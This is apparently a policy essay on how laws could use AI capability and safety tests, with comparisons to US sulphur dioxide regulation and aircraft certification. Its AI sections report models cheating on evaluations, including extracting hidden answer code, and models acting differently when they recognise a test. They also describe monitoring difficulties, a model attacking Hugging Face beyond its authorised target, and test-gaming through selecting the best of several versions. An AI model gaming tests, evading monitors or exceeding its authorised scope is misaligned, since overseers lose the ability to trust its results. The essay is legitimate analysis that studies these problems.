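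### Why ability stands in for harm

Nobody can directly test whether a model will help cause a pandemic, because a complete test would require an actual pandemic. The outcome also depends on who obtains the model, what software they connect to it and how well public health services respond.

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. If twelve developers operate for three years without a catastrophe, the record is consistent with a yearly risk of 8% for each developer, at the 95% confidence level. Even that estimate applies to next year only if next year's models resemble last year's. Signatories to the EU Code accept, in a recital of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the data do not yet permit a complete assessment of some risks. They agree to extrapolate from trends in research and adoption when they identify risks.

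A model's abilities are easier to measure than its inclinations, and they limit the harm it can do. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack will not carry one out, even if it is inclined to. One common measure of ability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessors.

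A low score on a capability test, if it is accurate, rules out a danger, but a highly capable model may be either safe or unsafe. In its June 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, METR (2026) said it had tested capability because it considered capability the more important limit on loss of control for current models. It expects alignment to matter more as capabilities improve. A law based on capability tests would therefore become less useful for telling safe models from unsafe ones as models became more dangerous.

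A law that names a test fixes the subject to examine and also the details of the test: its tasks, instructions, scoring rule, and the software that connects the model to the tasks. Each of these details can favour one way of building a model over another.

### One model, three time horizons

METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving it more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored the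 attempts that involved cheating. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical law that requires extra safeguards for models with time horizons above 40 hours, about a working week.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
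| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range | Yes |

Legislators could settle how to score cheating by writing METR's usual rule, which counts it as failure, into the law. But a model that cheats more would then get a shorter time horizon and look less dangerous, even though cheating is a sign of poor alignment. Counting cheating as success would instead lengthen the time horizon by giving the model credit for work it did not do.

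METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other test scores and the long-term trend in capabilities, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Experts can weigh other evidence like this when a test gives no reliable figure, but a law with a fixed threshold would still require a number. However, METR depended on OpenAI for the other scores, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published report. METR said that the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law that relied on expert judgement would have to give the experts more independence than METR had.

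### The software around the test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The games measure general problem-solving rather than safety, but a safety test could also produce two very different scores for the same model.

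The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI had already objected to the usual setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which was about GPT-5.6 Sol.

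Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% with the Standard harness. Astra would be exempt, although it can score much higher with features its own developer provides. The higher score is more relevant to a danger threshold, and the Code takes this approach by requiring evaluators to match the software and tools that people are expected to use with the model. If the law instead let every developer use its own software, regulators could no longer tell how much of a difference in scores came from the models.

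TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including TNW itself, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them.

A rule that names a specific harness can also favour some model designs over others. With the Standard harness, a model that keeps useful information in some form other than written notes will score below its actual ability. Under a capability threshold, its developer would face lighter regulation by accident. If the law set a minimum score instead, the developer might have to redesign the model to suit the harness.

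### A coding test that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair faults in real open-source programs. The model is given the code and a description of the fault, and its repair must pass hidden checks. OpenAI released the test in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. It became a standard measure of coding ability, which OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework.

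OpenAI abandoned the test 18 months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the hidden checks demanded details of one particular solution, so a test meant to measure results was prescribing a method. One check looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a model could repair the fault correctly and still fail because it had given the function another name.

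The other problem was contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

The audit found about 82 flawed problems among the 500. A model that failed these but solved all the others would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%. If a law had set a danger threshold at 90%, a model would have been more likely to cross it by recalling memorised answers than by programming better. A law that required a minimum score would have penalised a developer that removed the test problems from its training data.

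Replacing the test solved the problem only briefly. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After auditing this test too, OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws its recommendation. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people measure its models, but it had created SWE-bench Verified and was criticising its own work. A legislature as slow as the European standards bodies could have adopted SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI had abandoned both tests.

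### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests can also understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and never breaks its instructions in those. Testers will see it break instructions 2% of the time. If a later version recognises 95% of tests, they will see a rate of 0.5%, although its behaviour with real users has not changed.

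*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The team collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that a model shown one test and one real conversation will rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

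These scores measure how well models recognize tests when asked, but models may not raise the question unprompted. Some evidence suggests that they do. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning tests in 20% of cases to 80% during training. They also cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. More recently, the trade publication Forkast reported that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its own tasks, though it notes that they may be aware without saying so.

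Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which inserting or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites experiments in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, and one in which such thoughts had little or no effect on the answers. A test can therefore make one model look safer than it is and another look less safe, so a regulator cannot correct for the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

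Changing the test may help, and researchers have also tried changing the model during the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. Evaluators can do this only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals. A law that specified a question-and-answer test would not give them this access without a separate provision.

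Evaluation awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot show outsiders whether this has happened, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

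### Written reasoning as evidence

The Code asks developers to let outside evaluators read a model's written reasoning where it is available. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said reading this reasoning was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what happened when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is less informative for monitoring than Sol's, and that auditors need techniques that do not depend on it. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. Both can be true, but the less informative reasoning makes it harder for outsiders to check that Astra is better aligned.

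A right to read a model's reasoning is of little use if the reasoning doesn't reveal much. Regulators could go further and require readable reasoning, but this would exclude models that are safer for other reasons. Without such a rule, however, competition could also reduce the variety of ways to check a model. Some experts who spoke to Fortune feared that a design technique used in Astra would become normal at other companies. If that technique makes models cheaper or more capable but harder to monitor, developers may all adopt it even if they would prefer that nobody did.

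A performance-based rule might avoid prescribing the design by requiring developers to detect a set share of deliberately planted misbehaviour, whether they monitor the model's reasoning, its actions or its internal activity. Forkast reports that monitoring actions alone works better for Astra than for Sol, so a developer might meet such a rule by changing what it monitors. However, planted misbehaviour may be easier to catch than real misbehaviour.

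### What a shared test can and cannot do

A shared test gives developers a reason to choose methods that pass it. The contamination of SWE-bench Verified may have been accidental, since its problems came from public code. No company needed a particular score to sell its model legally. If the law required one, developers would have a strong motive to tune their models to the test, as carmakers tuned diesel engines to the emissions test.

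Developers can fit a model to a test without training on it. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of a model, each of which refuses 90% of dangerous requests. It runs all of them on the same public set of 500 requests and submits the version with the best score. If the versions' chance errors are independent, that version will average about 92.5% on the test and 90% on new requests. The company would pass a 92% standard without cheating, even though its model does not meet it.

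However, unusual methods need a shared test more than familiar ones do, because they have fewer precedents. If a company removes dangerous knowledge instead of training refusals, its best argument is that the same attackers get less help from its model under the same conditions. Without a common test, a regulator applying an equivalence clause would have to compare one company's experiments with another's. ARC Prize makes a similar case for its Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface.

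Both arguments are sound, but the features that make a test fair differ from those that make it easy to game. A comparison is fair if the models face the same tasks under the same conditions, even if developers do not know the tasks beforehand and the regulator changes them the next year. Regulators can therefore keep much of the benefit of a shared test while weakening the incentive to fit models to it. Some incentive will remain, because developers who know that a test measures refusals can raise their scores by working on refusals, even if the tasks are secret.

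### Hidden, renewed and independent tests

After its first SWE-bench audit, OpenAI called for more privately written tests such as GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. Such tests cost more than automatic scoring of public problems. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could discover the requirement for "get_annotation" only because they could read the checks. A regulator could make mistakes easier to find by publishing each set of tasks when it retires the set, so that developers can challenge past results.

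Replacing tests regularly also limits contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen the material, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. But replacing tests frequently makes it harder to compare models over time, unless some models are tested on both the old and new versions.

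New tests can also be written in response to new kinds of harm. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI created an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%. This is a large improvement on a real failure. But OpenAI wrote the test, trained the model and reported the result, and it lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment evaluations. Forkast reports that in simulations run by AISI, Astra wrote malicious code, created fake identities and put malware into software repositories. The two organisations set different tasks, so both results can be right, but a regulator who saw only OpenAI's would have been more reassured.

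Governments have begun to develop tests together. AISI leads an international network whose members include Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that a meeting in San Diego confirmed the network's new name and its focus on measurement. By then it had held three joint exercises:

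- In November 2024, members tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and discussed how differences in method affected the results, according to NIST, the US standards institute.
- The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes.
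- In July 2025, the network published tests of AI agents, which can plan and use tools. They covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office helped run the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

Testing one model on two platforms is a good way to catch differences like the one in ARC-AGI-3. But AISI says the third exercise is meant to build common best practices for testing agents. If every member adopts the same tasks and software, and not just the same way of reporting results, the network's several examiners will provide little independent evidence.

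Regulators that use several tests also have to decide what to do when the results disagree. Suppose five independent tests each wrongly fail 5% of safe models. Requiring a model to pass all five would then block about 23% of safe models, which would give developers a strong reason to oppose additional tests, especially unfamiliar ones. If examiners instead respond to a single failure by repeating the test and looking for the cause, a regulator can add a new test without letting the new test's errors decide whether a company may release a model.

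## US sulphur dioxide rules and innovation in pollution control

Since 1970 the United States has regulated sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants in three different ways, and researchers have compared what engineers invented under each. The gas irritates the eyes, nose and throat and contributes to acid rain. Power plants have produced about two-thirds of US sulphur dioxide emissions. Regulators can measure these emissions, but there is no comparable measure of catastrophic risk for regulators of advanced AI to use.

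The form of the sulphur dioxide rules changed what engineers worked on, even when firms could choose their method. The rule that gave plants the most freedom did not lead to the widest range of research.

### Three rules for coal plants

A plant can emit less sulphur dioxide by burning lower-sulphur coal, by cleaning the coal before burning it, or by installing a scrubber, which cleans the flue gas. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, report that commercial cleaning removes less than 30% of the coal's sulphur. Wet scrubbers, the most common type, now remove at least 95% of the sulphur dioxide. Dry scrubbers remove 80–90% and cost considerably less.

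In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in their fuel. Plants could use any combination of coal and equipment that met the limit.

Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, and in 1979 EPA required new plants to remove a percentage of their sulphur dioxide. According to *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001), a plant had to either remove 90% and emit less than 1.2 pounds, or remove 70% and emit less than 0.6 pounds. Popp says Congress wanted to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal, which power companies might otherwise have stopped buying.

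In 1990 Congress repealed the percentage requirement and created tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of sulphur dioxide emissions. Under emissions trading, a polluter can meet its obligation by buying extra reductions from others that have gone below their limits (Driesen 2003, *Does Emissions Trading Encourage Innovation?*). About 260 of the dirtiest generating units joined in 1995, with enough free allowances to emit 2.5 pounds per million Btu. Most other plants joined in 2000, under a national cap of about half the 1980 emissions.

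### One plant under each rule

A hypothetical plant of about 500 megawatts, burning 30 trillion Btu of coal a year, shows how the choices changed. It can buy high-sulphur, medium or low-sulphur coal, which would release 8, 1.5 or 0.7 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu, respectively, if burned untreated. In the table's entries for the 1990 law, the plant is one of the units that joined in 1995 and receives 37,500 free allowances a year.

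| Method | Pounds emitted per million Btu | 1971 limit | 1979 rule | Allowances, from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-sulphur coal, untreated | 8.0 | Illegal | Illegal | Must buy 82,500 |
| High-sulphur coal, 85% scrubbed | 1.2 | Legal | Illegal | Can sell 19,500 |
| High-sulphur coal, 90% scrubbed | 0.8 | Legal | Legal | Can sell 25,500 |
| High-sulphur coal, 95% scrubbed | 0.4 | Legal | Legal | Can sell 31,500 |
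| Medium coal, cleaned to remove 25% | 1.1 | Legal | Illegal | Can sell about 20,600 |
| Low-sulphur coal, untreated | 0.7 | Legal | Illegal | Can sell 27,000 |
| Low-sulphur coal, 80% scrubbed | 0.14 | Legal | Legal | Can sell 35,400 |

Under the 1979 rule, a coal plant could burn the dirtiest coal with a scrubber and emit 0.8 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu, but it could not burn low-sulphur coal without a scrubber and emit 0.7 pounds. The rule required plants to remove a percentage of their sulphur dioxide, however little they emitted.

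The 1979 rule also gave the plant no reason to buy a scrubber that removed 95% instead of 90%. With allowances, the better scrubber would free allowances for another 6,000 tons a year, worth $600,000 at a price of $100 a ton. The plant could also keep burning untreated high-sulphur coal if it bought enough allowances and met any state limits that protected local air.

### How a number can dictate a technique

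EPA's 1979 rule set a performance standard and did not order plants to install scrubbers. It required plants to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 70% to 90%, measured against what their own coal would have emitted untreated. Buying cleaner coal could lower the requirement from 90% to 70%, but plants still needed scrubbers because coal cleaning alone could not achieve a 70% reduction.

An AI standard would have the same problem if it required safeguards to block 90% of the dangerous answers a model would otherwise give, instead of limiting how often the finished model gives dangerous answers.

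A regulator can also favour a technique by using it to set the limit. A Federal Register notice from 1985, available in the archive of EPA (2015), describes how the agency regulated foul-smelling sulphur gases from digesters. EPA decided that burning the exhaust gases was the best demonstrated technology, and set a limit of 5 parts per million because well-designed, well-run incinerators could achieve it. Operators may use another method, but a cheaper one that reached 8 parts per million would not comply, even if the extra 3 parts did little harm.

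Driesen, a law professor, thinks critics exaggerate how much American environmental law dictates technology. Taylor and colleagues cite his finding that many provisions severely restrict EPA's power to require a particular method. They add that EPA may have given the opposite impression by basing its limits on a demonstrated technology. Driesen is right about the legal form, but a company choosing equipment also has to consider which methods can meet the limit.

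According to Popp, EPA told applicants for permits for large new plants in 1987 to start with the most stringent control technology available. They could reject it only by showing that it was technically or economically infeasible, and then had to consider the next most stringent. This could help a new method spread once it outperformed existing ones. It could also discourage firms from inventing a better method, because regulators might then require everyone to use it. Popp mentions this possibility but does not test it.

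### Patents and scrubber efficiency

The number of patents on sulphur dioxide control fell after 1990, although economists had generally predicted that a market in allowances would produce more innovation than a fixed requirement. Popp therefore used a federal survey of power plants from 1985 to 1997 to examine whether the patents had changed in kind. For 180 scrubbers, he compared the share of sulphur dioxide that each removed with the stock of relevant patents when the plant installed it.

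New patents take time to influence products, and old ones become obsolete, so Popp gave a patent granted *s* years earlier a weight of e^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25(*s*+1))), which peaks at about 0.48 after four years. He added up the weighted patents for each year and estimated how the total affected removal rates, with a separate term for patents granted since 1990. He also controlled for the price of low-sulphur coal, the coal each scrubber was designed for and the rules each plant faced.

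| | Patents granted before the market's effects | Patents granted in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Change in removal rate from one patent, after four years | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| Change from one year's patents | 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points | 1.58 percentage points |
| Annual saving per scrubber from one patent, after four years (1982 dollars) | $4,077 | $6,445 |

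The earlier patents had no statistically significant effect on removal rates. They did reduce costs, although each saved little compared with the average scrubber's running cost of $3.05 million a year. Popp estimates that one earlier patent saved the industry about $6 million over the life of the scrubbers, four times the average research spending behind an American patent. The earlier rules thus encouraged useful work, but it mostly made compliance cheaper.

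The scrubbers plants bought fit this explanation. Of the 41 installed under the 1979 rule, 18 removed exactly 90% of the sulphur dioxide and only seven removed more. Of the 26 installed under the 1990 law, 19 removed at least 95%.

But 26 scrubbers are a small sample for the market years. The stock of patents granted since 1990 also starts at zero and then grows, so Popp's estimate could partly reflect something else that raised removal rates during the decade. One candidate is a provision that gave plants extra allowances for technology that removed at least 90% of sulphur dioxide, which rewarded a particular level of control in addition to the ordinary incentive to sell allowances.

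### Rapid progress before the market

Taylor and colleagues give the earlier rules much more credit. They found 2,681 relevant patents from 1887 to 1997. Inventors filed at most four a year before 1970, while the United States had no binding national standards, and at least 76 a year afterwards. The number of American scrubber suppliers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

Government research money seems to have mattered less than the rules. In the long series of patents, the dates of laws and rules explain 39% of the variation, while public research spending explains 4%. This comparison somewhat favours the rules, because Taylor and colleagues chose the years in which they expected inventors to respond to each one. But their interviews and conference papers also point to the rules. Patents peaked in 1988, before Congress passed the new acid rain law that inventors expected.

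Scrubbers also improved as operators gained experience. Early ones corroded and clogged, and workers sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite. Across 88 American plants, each doubling of the electricity generated with wet limestone scrubbers reduced the scrubbers' adjusted operating costs by 17%. The capital cost of a standard scrubber halved over about twenty years. By 1989 the best wet scrubbers removed 95% of sulphur dioxide, so most of the improvement came before the 1990 law. *Effect of Government Actions on Technological Innovation for SO2 Control* (2003), an earlier article by the same team, fitted curves to these improvements in cost and performance.

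Taylor and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not show the allowance market to be better at encouraging innovation. They add that it might be worse, because when a plant with low costs sells an allowance, the buyer has less need to cut its own pollution. The market therefore weakens the buyer's incentive to innovate while strengthening the seller's. Low allowance prices reduced the incentive further. Forecasters had expected $250–350 a ton at first, but prices fell to around $100.

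### Amount, direction and variety

Popp found more patents before 1990 than after, as did Taylor and colleagues. They disagree about the direction of invention, particularly whether the earlier work made scrubbers remove more pollution.

Both studies took their removal rates from the same federal survey. Taylor and colleagues tracked the technology's progress, including the best removal rate that suppliers could offer, while Popp measured how patents affected the scrubbers that plants bought. A plant required to remove 90% might buy a 90% scrubber even if a supplier offered 95%. Popp observes that plants declined more efficient scrubbers when their rules did not require them.

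Some of the improvement he credits to patents from the 1990s may therefore have come from older inventions that plants only then had a reason to buy. He tested this by assuming that patents took 17 years to reach their full effect, and the earlier patents still made almost no difference. The test makes this explanation less likely but cannot rule it out, because it still relies on which scrubbers plants bought. The safest conclusion is that engineers learned to build scrubbers that exceeded the 1979 rule's requirements, but the rule gave plants little reason to buy them.

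The order of events also limits what either study can show about markets. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that wet scrubbers were already mature by 1990 and that a market might have encouraged more invention if it had come earlier.

The diversity of methods depends more on the variety of inventions than on their number. Patents on coal cleaning grew quickly in the early 1970s, when cleaned coal could help a new plant meet the limit. They fell sharply after the 1979 rule made cleaning insufficient, even though the government kept funding cleaning research, and they did not recover after 1990. In their companion article, *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants* (2005), Taylor and colleagues conclude that strict rules focus invention on certain technologies.

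The 1979 rule encouraged dry scrubbers as an alternative to wet scrubbers, because they could meet the 70% requirement for low-sulphur coal. Bills in Congress during the 1980s led suppliers to expect a large market for dry scrubbers at older plants, and EPA moved its research towards them. The 1990 law then made it cheapest for many power companies to burn low-sulphur coal at most of their plants and install a few wet scrubbers elsewhere, so the expected market for dry scrubbers disappeared.

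Allowances thus increased the variety of methods in use but weakened research into one of them. Popp cites an estimate that scrubbers achieved 45% of the reductions in 1995 and fuel changes the other 55%. Many of the fuel changes were possible because railway deregulation, which had little to do with the pollution rules, had made western coal cheaper to transport. Firms that can choose any method can use whichever is cheapest now, and they may stop funding methods that could be better later.

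Taylor and colleagues recommend strict standards that leave the choice of method open and that regulators revise regularly, perhaps every five years. Regular revision can be difficult in practice. Popp says the law already required EPA to review its standards for new plants every four years. In its *Standards of Performance for Electric Utility Steam Generating Units* (2006), EPA was still amending the standards for plants whose construction began after September 1978.

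### Waivers for new technology

In 1977 Congress tried to protect untested methods directly by adding section 111(j) to the Clean Air Act. The section lets EPA temporarily excuse a new plant from the usual standard so that the owner can try an innovative system. The system must be likely to reduce emissions more than the standard requires, or as much at a lower cost. The owner must also show that the system would not create an unreasonable risk to public health.

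EPA addressed this provision in a 1985 notice on digesters, so the waivers were not purely theoretical. The agency does not appear to have published a count of them, and neither Popp nor Taylor and colleagues measured the waivers' effect on invention.

The provision's terms give some reasons to expect few applications. A waiver lasts at most seven years, or until four years after the plant starts operating if that is sooner. If the new system fails, the owner has to pay for conventional equipment as well. EPA can grant only as many waivers as it needs to find out whether a system works, so a supplier could use them to build a demonstration but not to sell the system widely before it met the standard. An owner who can buy a proven scrubber has little to gain from trying a new system unless it promises large savings.

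Another exception in EPA's power-plant rules favours particular technologies. Under *40 C.F.R. § 60.47Da*, EPA can issue commercial demonstration permits for several ways of burning or processing coal. The rule limits the capacity for each, such as 400 to 3,000 megawatts for atmospheric fluidised beds, and caps the total at 15,000 megawatts. These permits allow trials much larger than a single plant, but an inventor whose method does not fit a listed category cannot use them.

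In the 1990 law, *42 U.S.C. § 7651n* exempts some clean-coal projects from the standards for new plants. The exemption covers permanent demonstrations that rebuild an existing plant, and it applies to any pollutant whose potential emissions will not increase. Because this condition protects the public by requiring a result, it leaves more room for different techniques, though only within clean-coal technology.

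### Limits of the comparison

Allowances work because instruments can record emissions continuously at the stack, and a ton from one plant counts the same as a ton from another. Regulators sometimes have to adapt even these measurements. EPA's *Responses to 40 CFR Part 75 Petitions* (2025) includes an approval of alternative monitoring for three hydrogen-burning units at one plant. EPA could judge that request against a known physical quantity, but a regulator assessing a new AI test would not have one.

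A scrubber failure can also be offset in a way that the worst AI accidents cannot. If an experimental scrubber breaks down for a week, the plant emits more sulphur dioxide, and its owner can repair the scrubber or buy allowances from a plant that has emitted less. The extra pollution may harm people near the plant, but the national total need not rise.

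## Small aircraft and offshore platforms: safety goals with a choice of methods

The waivers in the Clean Air Act treated an untested method as a temporary exception. Regulators of small aircraft and offshore oil platforms have tried to build a choice of methods into their ordinary rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety goals for small aeroplanes and accepts more than one way of showing that a design meets them. Britain requires each offshore operator to make its own argument that its platform is safe. Both systems give firms a wide legal choice of methods, but how much of that choice firms can use depends on whether the regulator has the time and knowledge to judge a new method.

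### From 32 instrument rules to one

Part 23 of the US aviation regulations covers aeroplanes that carry up to 19 passengers and weigh up to 19,000 pounds at take-off. For decades it specified design features, such as an airspeed indicator with a red line at the speed a pilot must never exceed, a yellow arc for the caution range and a green arc for normal flight. *Aviation Certification* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the FAA condensed 32 rules on instruments and equipment into one. The new rule, section 23.2610, requires in general terms that markings be conspicuous and clearly indicate their function. A maker of digital displays can meet it with a layout that the old rules did not provide for.

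An applicant could depart from the old Part 23 by asking for an exemption, a special condition for an unusual feature, or a finding that its design had an equivalent level of safety, but each took time and added to the project's cost. According to the FAA's final rule, *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), the prevailing view in the industry was that a firm could reduce its business risk only by avoiding novel designs and test methods. In 2013 Congress told the FAA to replace its prescriptive rules with performance-based ones, which took effect on 30 August 2017.

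The old rules also sorted aeroplanes by weight and engine type. Weight and engine type had once been a good guide to complexity, but manufacturers learned to build light aeroplanes with high performance. The FAA tightened the rules to cover these aeroplanes, so the makers of simple ones had to meet the stricter rules too. AI laws that use a training threshold could burden developers of simple models in the same way if legislators lower the threshold to cover small but capable models.

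The FAA kept its detailed rules for cockpit voice recorders and flight data recorders. BendixKing, which makes aircraft electronics, complained that the rules used about 1,000 words where 100 would do. The agency replied that investigators need consistent data from every aircraft. The same reasoning would support the central system for AI incident reports that Coglianese and Crum suggest, since a regulator can standardise how failures are recorded without prescribing the design.

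### Three ways to show compliance

A goal such as conspicuous markings is too general for an engineer to build from or an inspector to check, so each applicant also needs a means of compliance. Under Part 23, this is a detailed design standard that achieves the safety aim of the rule. Applicants can get one from three sources.

| Source | What the applicant does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Industry standards | Follows standards from ASTM International that the FAA has accepted | Written for traditional aeroplanes |
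| The old Part 23 | Follows the prescriptive rules that applied before 2017 | Built around older technology |
| The applicant's own proposal | Writes a standard and shows that it achieves the rule's aim | The FAA must review it first |

ASTM is a private standards organisation. Manufacturers, industry groups, FAA staff and foreign regulators draft and vote on standards in its small aircraft committee. The FAA then decides whether to accept each standard, often with changes. Its first notice, FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018), listed 63 means of compliance from 30 ASTM standards, and the FAA had changed 17 of the 63. By the time of FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), the standards covered 65 sections of Part 23.

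An applicant can combine the three sources. ASTM's standards do not cover buoyancy, for instance, so a seaplane maker can use the old Part 23 for that and ASTM for the rest. If a company wants to protect passengers with an airbag in the seat instead of the usual shoulder harness, it writes down the standard its airbag will meet and explains how that standard satisfies the rule on protecting occupants. A specialist branch of the FAA decides whether to accept the standard, and a local office checks that the finished design meets it.

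Manufacturers' freedom to choose a method is limited because the FAA still decides which results count. FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), the current list, rules out "descent arrest systems", such as a parachute for the whole aeroplane, for meeting the rule on stalls. A manufacturer might believe that a parachute would save more lives than gentler behaviour in a stall, but it could not use one to meet this rule, because the rule's goal concerns the stall rather than the passengers' survival.

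The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also moved towards performance-based rules. It publishes acceptable means of compliance, and a firm that follows them meets the corresponding rule. Under the EU's rules for airlines, an operator that wants to use an alternative must send its national authority a full description and an assessment showing that the alternative meets the law, then wait for approval. The authority then tells EASA and the other member states what it accepted. A manufacturer instead agrees its means of compliance with EASA while the agency certifies the design.

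Before the American rule took effect, the engineering company Abbott Aerospace objected that ASTM's standards would become law in practice, because they were the only realistic way to certify an aeroplane. The FAA replied that nobody would have to use them, and it expected to accept proposals from individuals, companies and other standards bodies. It conceded that using a method it had already accepted would probably be quicker.

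### The record since 2017

The new system started slowly. By July 2020 the FAA had approved 11 modifications to existing aeroplanes under the new rules but no new types, although 11 applications for new types were under review. The agency accepted its first ASTM standards in May 2018 and neither accepted nor rejected another until September 2020, though ASTM issued four updates in between. One applicant told GAO it had waited two years for full approval of its own means of compliance. Both industry and FAA staff said certification could take longer than before.

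One reason is that a broad goal is harder to check than a detailed rule. ASTM's standards did not match the FAA's rules one to one, so applicants had to draw up documents linking them. Staff at one office said an applicant had produced ten times the documentation it would have needed under the old rules. Some officials and companies also checked proposals against the old Part 23, in case a new standard had left out something important. This was sensible, but it means a design far from the old rules will raise more questions even where the new goal permits it.

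According to GAO's updates to its audit, the FAA published a table in 2022 linking each rule to the relevant standards, and has since given staff clearer procedures. By March 2025 approval times had fallen, and the agency had issued no special conditions or exemptions for aircraft under the new rules. But very few of these aircraft were in service, so the FAA expected to wait quite some time before it could compare their safety with that of older designs.

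The absence of special conditions is weaker evidence than it looks. The FAA used to write them when a detailed rule did not suit a new design. A broad goal suits almost any design, so the difficult discussion is now about the means of compliance. The fall in approval times is more encouraging, though conventional designs could account for most of it.

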